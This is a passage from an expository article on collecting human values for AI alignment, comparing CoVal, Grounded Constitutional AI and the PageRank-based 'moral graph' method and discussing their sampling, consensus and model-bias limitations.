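Small samples are another obstacle. CoVal has about 17 participants per prompt, so if a third of them live in the United States, a typical prompt has five or six US residents. Their average ratings could change a lot if one person dropped out. Researchers can pool results across many prompts, but they would learn little about what the group wants on any single question.

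Training makes this harder because a single model needs a single reward. OpenAI says future work could define several default behaviors, each reflecting different values. People could then choose the one they prefer, though only from those the developer offers.

### Principles based on people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences*, a preprint by Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), describes Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), a method meant to draw common principles from what people write about their values. GCAI produces a constitution rather than a separate rubric for each prompt.

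A preference can have several explanations. In one example, a user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator thought the shorter reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English, but someone who saw only the choice could easily conclude that the annotator wanted more detail.

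GCAI uses two kinds of text: reasons that annotators gave for preferring particular answers, and general statements about how AI should behave. It has four steps:

- A language model rewrites each text as one or more general principles.
- A program groups principles with similar meanings.
- A model summarizes the most typical principles in each group.
- The method scores the summaries and keeps the best ones.

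For principles based on annotators' reasons, the score measures how well the principle predicts people's preferences. General statements come with no preferences to predict, so their score measures how similar the statements in a group are to each other. Bell and colleagues use this similarity as a rough proxy for consensus, but it is a weak one, because twenty people who all wrote that AI should never discuss religion would form a very tight group however many others disagreed.

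The grouping step for general statements is meant to represent different values in proportion, with at least three statements in each group. But the final constitution in the experiment had only ten principles, five from each source, so most groups were left out. A longer constitution would represent more of them.

In a survey, 51 people compared this constitution with one from an earlier method that infers principles from preferences without the reasons. Forty-one preferred the GCAI version for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI behavior in the United States. The survey doesn't show how much the reasons helped, because GCAI also had the general statements, which mention safety, fairness and tone much more often. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they saw little difference between the two sets. The earlier method's principles scored slightly higher on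 fairness, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 4.08.

Bell and colleagues say that GCAI produces only candidate principles, which the people affected should discuss and ratify. They warn against treating the scores as signs of support, because the people whose words went into the principles never saw the results. The warning applies equally to CoVal-core, whose participants didn't vote on the merged criteria.

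### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject both averaging values and voting on them. They argue that people often disagree because they have different situations in mind, and that an average loses this information. They also argue that people's values improve as they learn, so the most popular value reflects the middle of the group rather than its wisest members.

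Their alternative begins with an interview in which GPT-4 asks a participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the model asks what they pay attention to when making such choices themselves. It then writes a "values card" for the participant to edit. A participant who starts with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about encouraging the girl to decide for herself, while one who starts with obedience to a religious leader might end up with a card about helping her find people with more life experience. A chatbot can follow both cards, even though the original positions seem opposed.

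Participants next judge which values are wiser in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the move becomes a link in the "moral graph". PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then finds the leading values for each context. A value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values, so it can come first without getting the most direct votes.

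Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on three divisive questions with 500 Americans, who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent considered the graph fair even if their value didn't win. On the abortion question, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top under PageRank, although nobody had designated her an expert.

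For the fever question, the graph might rank calm higher when a parent is panicking at night and completeness higher when a parent is preparing for a trip. A rubric for each prompt can make the same distinction, but the graph also records who proposed each value and which votes put it ahead, so someone who objects to a value can trace it back to those votes. Anyone training a model on the graph would still have to turn its values into rewards, and the researchers leave that training to future work.

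In this method, a majority vote still decides whether each link exists, and the finished graph doesn't show how the minority would have ranked the two values. About 4 percent of the time, the researchers couldn't resolve a conflict, so they left it out and made no recommendation between the values, which leaves the choice to the model, as a rubric without weights does.

GPT-4 also has a lot of influence. It drafts the cards, suggests which values might be wiser versions of others, and writes stories meant to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases. A participant who is persuaded by a story about a parent learning to value calm over completeness might have been persuaded just as readily by a story about the opposite change. Researchers could test this by showing each version to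 half of the participants.
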